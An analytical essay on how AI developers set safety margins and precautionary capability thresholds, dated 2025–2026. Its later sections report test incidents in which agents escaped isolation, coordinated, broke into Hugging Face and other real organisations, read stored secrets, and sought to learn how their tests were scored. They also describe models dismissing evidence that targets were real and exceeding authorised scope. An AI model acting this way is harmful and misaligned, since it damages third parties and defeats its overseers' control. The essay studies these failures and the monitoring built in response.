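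Anthropic is right that nobody could verify the figure of 6. The argument is much weaker for the test interval, because a developer can measure time and computation far more precisely than danger. A developer that is unsure how large a buffer should be also has reason to publish a range and the method behind it, so that results from later models can show whether the range was right.

Suppose a developer's honest estimate is that its tests trigger somewhere between 2-fold and 10-fold below the level of concern. If the buffer is only 2-fold and the developer tests after every 4-fold increase in effective compute, a model could reach twice the level of concern before the next test. To prevent this, the developer would have to test before each doubling of effective compute, or find a test with a buffer it could estimate better.

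## Did the margins for AI models hold in 2025 and 2026?

A developer that cannot show a model is below a capability threshold can assume the model has reached it and turn on the safeguards, without estimating how far its tests may understate the model's abilities. This practice, called precautionary classification, is the main safety margin that AI developers have used in place of a numerical one.

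Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI applied safeguards to several releases before anyone had shown that the models were dangerous. But in 2026, models from both companies broke into real organisations' computers during tests in which those safeguards were switched off.

The cost-ratio rule for the road bridge also applies to this decision. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 99 times as bad as protecting a harmless one, a developer should add safeguards once the chance of danger exceeds 1%. Developers say they "cannot rule out" the danger, which could mean a chance of 2% or 40%, so outsiders can't tell how wide the margin is.

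### Two models that nobody could clear

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its level 3 protections. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported that the model did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work. Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, though it did not claim that the model had.

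The protections included tighter security and measures to stop the model helping with certain weapons-related tasks. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the protections before they became necessary, and said it would keep evaluating the model's abilities.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, treating it as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the agent as combining web research, a remote browser and a terminal for running code. Fortune (2025) reports that the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as a model for other developers.

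However, AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that the agent performed much like earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had o3 by April, yet in June it still described its models as approaching the High level in biology. If there was nearly as much doubt about o3, as there may have been, the precaution came about three months late. Alternatively, the browser and terminal may have made the agent more useful than its scores suggested.

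The best later evidence is the laboratory trial in which novices who used language models did no better than novices who had only the internet. The caution may therefore have been unnecessary for complete beginners, but the trial was small and did not test trained biologists.

By the time the results came out in February 2026, the precaution had become routine. OpenAI had used almost the same wording for GPT-5 and was treating its other recent models as High in biology too. A developer that adds safeguards because it lacks evidence needs some idea of what evidence would let it remove them.

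### A forecast that came true in three months

OpenAI had more warning about hacking. A model at its High level could attack well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies and industrial sites. In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below that level, but expected models to cross it "in the near future". The next month, it began planning as though every new model might reach High.

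OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* judged GPT-5.2-Codex below High as well. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in hacking. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. The chief executive, Sam Altman, left out this uncertainty when he announced that the model "hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reports.

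OpenAI trained the model to refuse malicious requests, monitored its use and limited some advanced features to trusted users. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company also sent high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2.

The forecast was right, though "the near future" was vague. Planning for High before any model reached it mattered more, because it meant safeguards were in place on the day of release.

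The evidence that caution was needed is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems during a test, although Anthropic did not discover this until August. This doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High capability level, because not every break-in requires that much skill. But by July, OpenAI's models were finding previously unknown flaws in real systems, so the safeguards were at most a few months early.

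### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI then faced the same question about its top level, Critical, with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

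By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence. It reported that Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. The model might have seen some answers during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and found two previously unknown flaws during it. In assessments led by experts, Astra also defeated the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, so the precaution of 7 August had been right.

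| Date | Model | OpenAI's judgement on hacking | Days since the first High classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High, but later models expected to reach it soon | – |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | 0 |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cannot rule out Critical | 183 |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 208 |

The High classification came almost seven months before the Critical one, but OpenAI had less time than that to prepare because Astra needed its stronger safeguards while it was still being trained and tested. If GPT-5.3-Codex was actually below High, the time between models reaching High and reaching Critical was also shorter than the time between the two classifications.

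Anthropic uses 9-fold yearly growth in effective compute as an example. At that rate, effective compute grows 3.5-fold in 208 days. If a developer tested only after every 4-fold increase, its models could have gone from just below High to Critical between two tests.

Six months was still enough time to prepare, but OpenAI was not ready. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still paused until they met the new security standard. OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards around its products in response to the High classification, but Critical also required safeguards inside the company.

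OpenAI planned to release Astra but limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol, so it failed about a fifth as often. Other filters were meant to catch some of the requests it failed to refuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

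### When the tests reached real systems

To find out what a model can do, testers often switch off the safeguards that protect the public. They then rely on the isolation of the test environment to prevent harm. In 2026 that isolation failed at both companies.

OpenAI had checked its test environments and believed they would keep AI agents off the internet and, in most cases, isolated from each other. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated communicated with each other, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems.

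OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. Commanders at Castle Bravo also waited after the radiation monitor on Rongerik went off the scale.

OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not extended its product safeguards to all internal tests. In a later experiment, using the normal ChatGPT setup made a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

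OpenAI ran these checks when it already knew what to look for. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour, could not confirm the results. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains that their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards worked.

The attack also raises doubts about OpenAI's capability levels. The internal model behind most of it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. Yet hundreds of agents planned and carried out a break-in without human direction, which comes fairly close to OpenAI's definition of Critical. METR found that the agents did things together that they could not have done alone. A test of one agent can therefore understate the danger from many working together, even when the testers bring out everything it can do.

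Anthropic made the simpler mistake of telling its Claude models that they had no internet access when an environment run by a testing partner was connected. Neither company knew about the connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. At least two of the organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins.

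Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a sample of a few hundred would almost certainly have missed the problem. Even the full review missed the January incident, which was in records that the first search had overlooked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Its assumption about internet access had been wrong in at least some tests for about six months.

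Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. It admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. In a simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic can disconnect a test from the internet, but the harmful behavior that remains in the newer models will be harder to fix.

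### Half an hour to prove a false alarm

Both companies widened their margins after the incidents. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. For models at least as capable as Sol, it also began monitoring all reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and all tests that involved tools.

In June, the test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI's staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they must pause even if they are unsure whether the danger is real.

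A problem can still grow in half an hour. METR reports that more than 50 agents joined the main unauthorised discussion within a few hours of its first message. At that rate, the group could double in an hour or less. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, which could bring the total delay to an hour.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review first found signs of internet access. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August. The company concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its testing partners must now check that the environment is isolated before every test, monitor the model as it runs and confirm that each task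 has a solution.

The last requirement is sensible because models may look for ways around a task they can't solve. Of the tasks that agents at OpenAI discussed during the Hugging Face incident, 93% were among 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved.

More alarms will help only if people take them seriously. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. But human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer.

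In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due out in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 28 September, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Anthropic's early decision on its AI research threshold and its 14-day wait, both from November, involve acting before the danger appears in test results.

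### Did the margins come early enough?

The developers can point out that they added safeguards to Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex without proof that the models were dangerous, and before anyone used them to cause a disaster. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. When the developers found problems in their tests, they stopped work at considerable cost.

The lack of a biological disaster is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, since a major human-caused epidemic was very unlikely in any one year even without them.

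The safety margins for hacking tests at OpenAI and Anthropic were too small, and both companies enlarged them only after their assumptions had failed. OpenAI paused training after its agents had broken into another company, and Anthropic checked its own tests only after OpenAI disclosed that attack.

The damage was limited partly because of what the models were trying to do. METR thinks the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task. One Claude model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually continued the attack. A safety margin should not depend on models happening to have limited aims or happening to stop themselves.

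Developers could check whether the early classifications were necessary by retesting Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex with today's best tools and no safeguards. If a model reached its threshold, the precaution protected against a real danger. If it fell well short, the margin was larger than necessary. Records of blocked requests would also help, especially if outside reviewers could judge how many came from people capable of causing serious harm.

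Developers could publish how often models get past their isolation during tests, along with the number of runs, so that outsiders could compare the rates before and after the changes of 2026. When a developer next makes a "cannot rule out" announcement, its margin will have come early enough if it already has the safeguards it needs and doesn't have to pause any work to install them.
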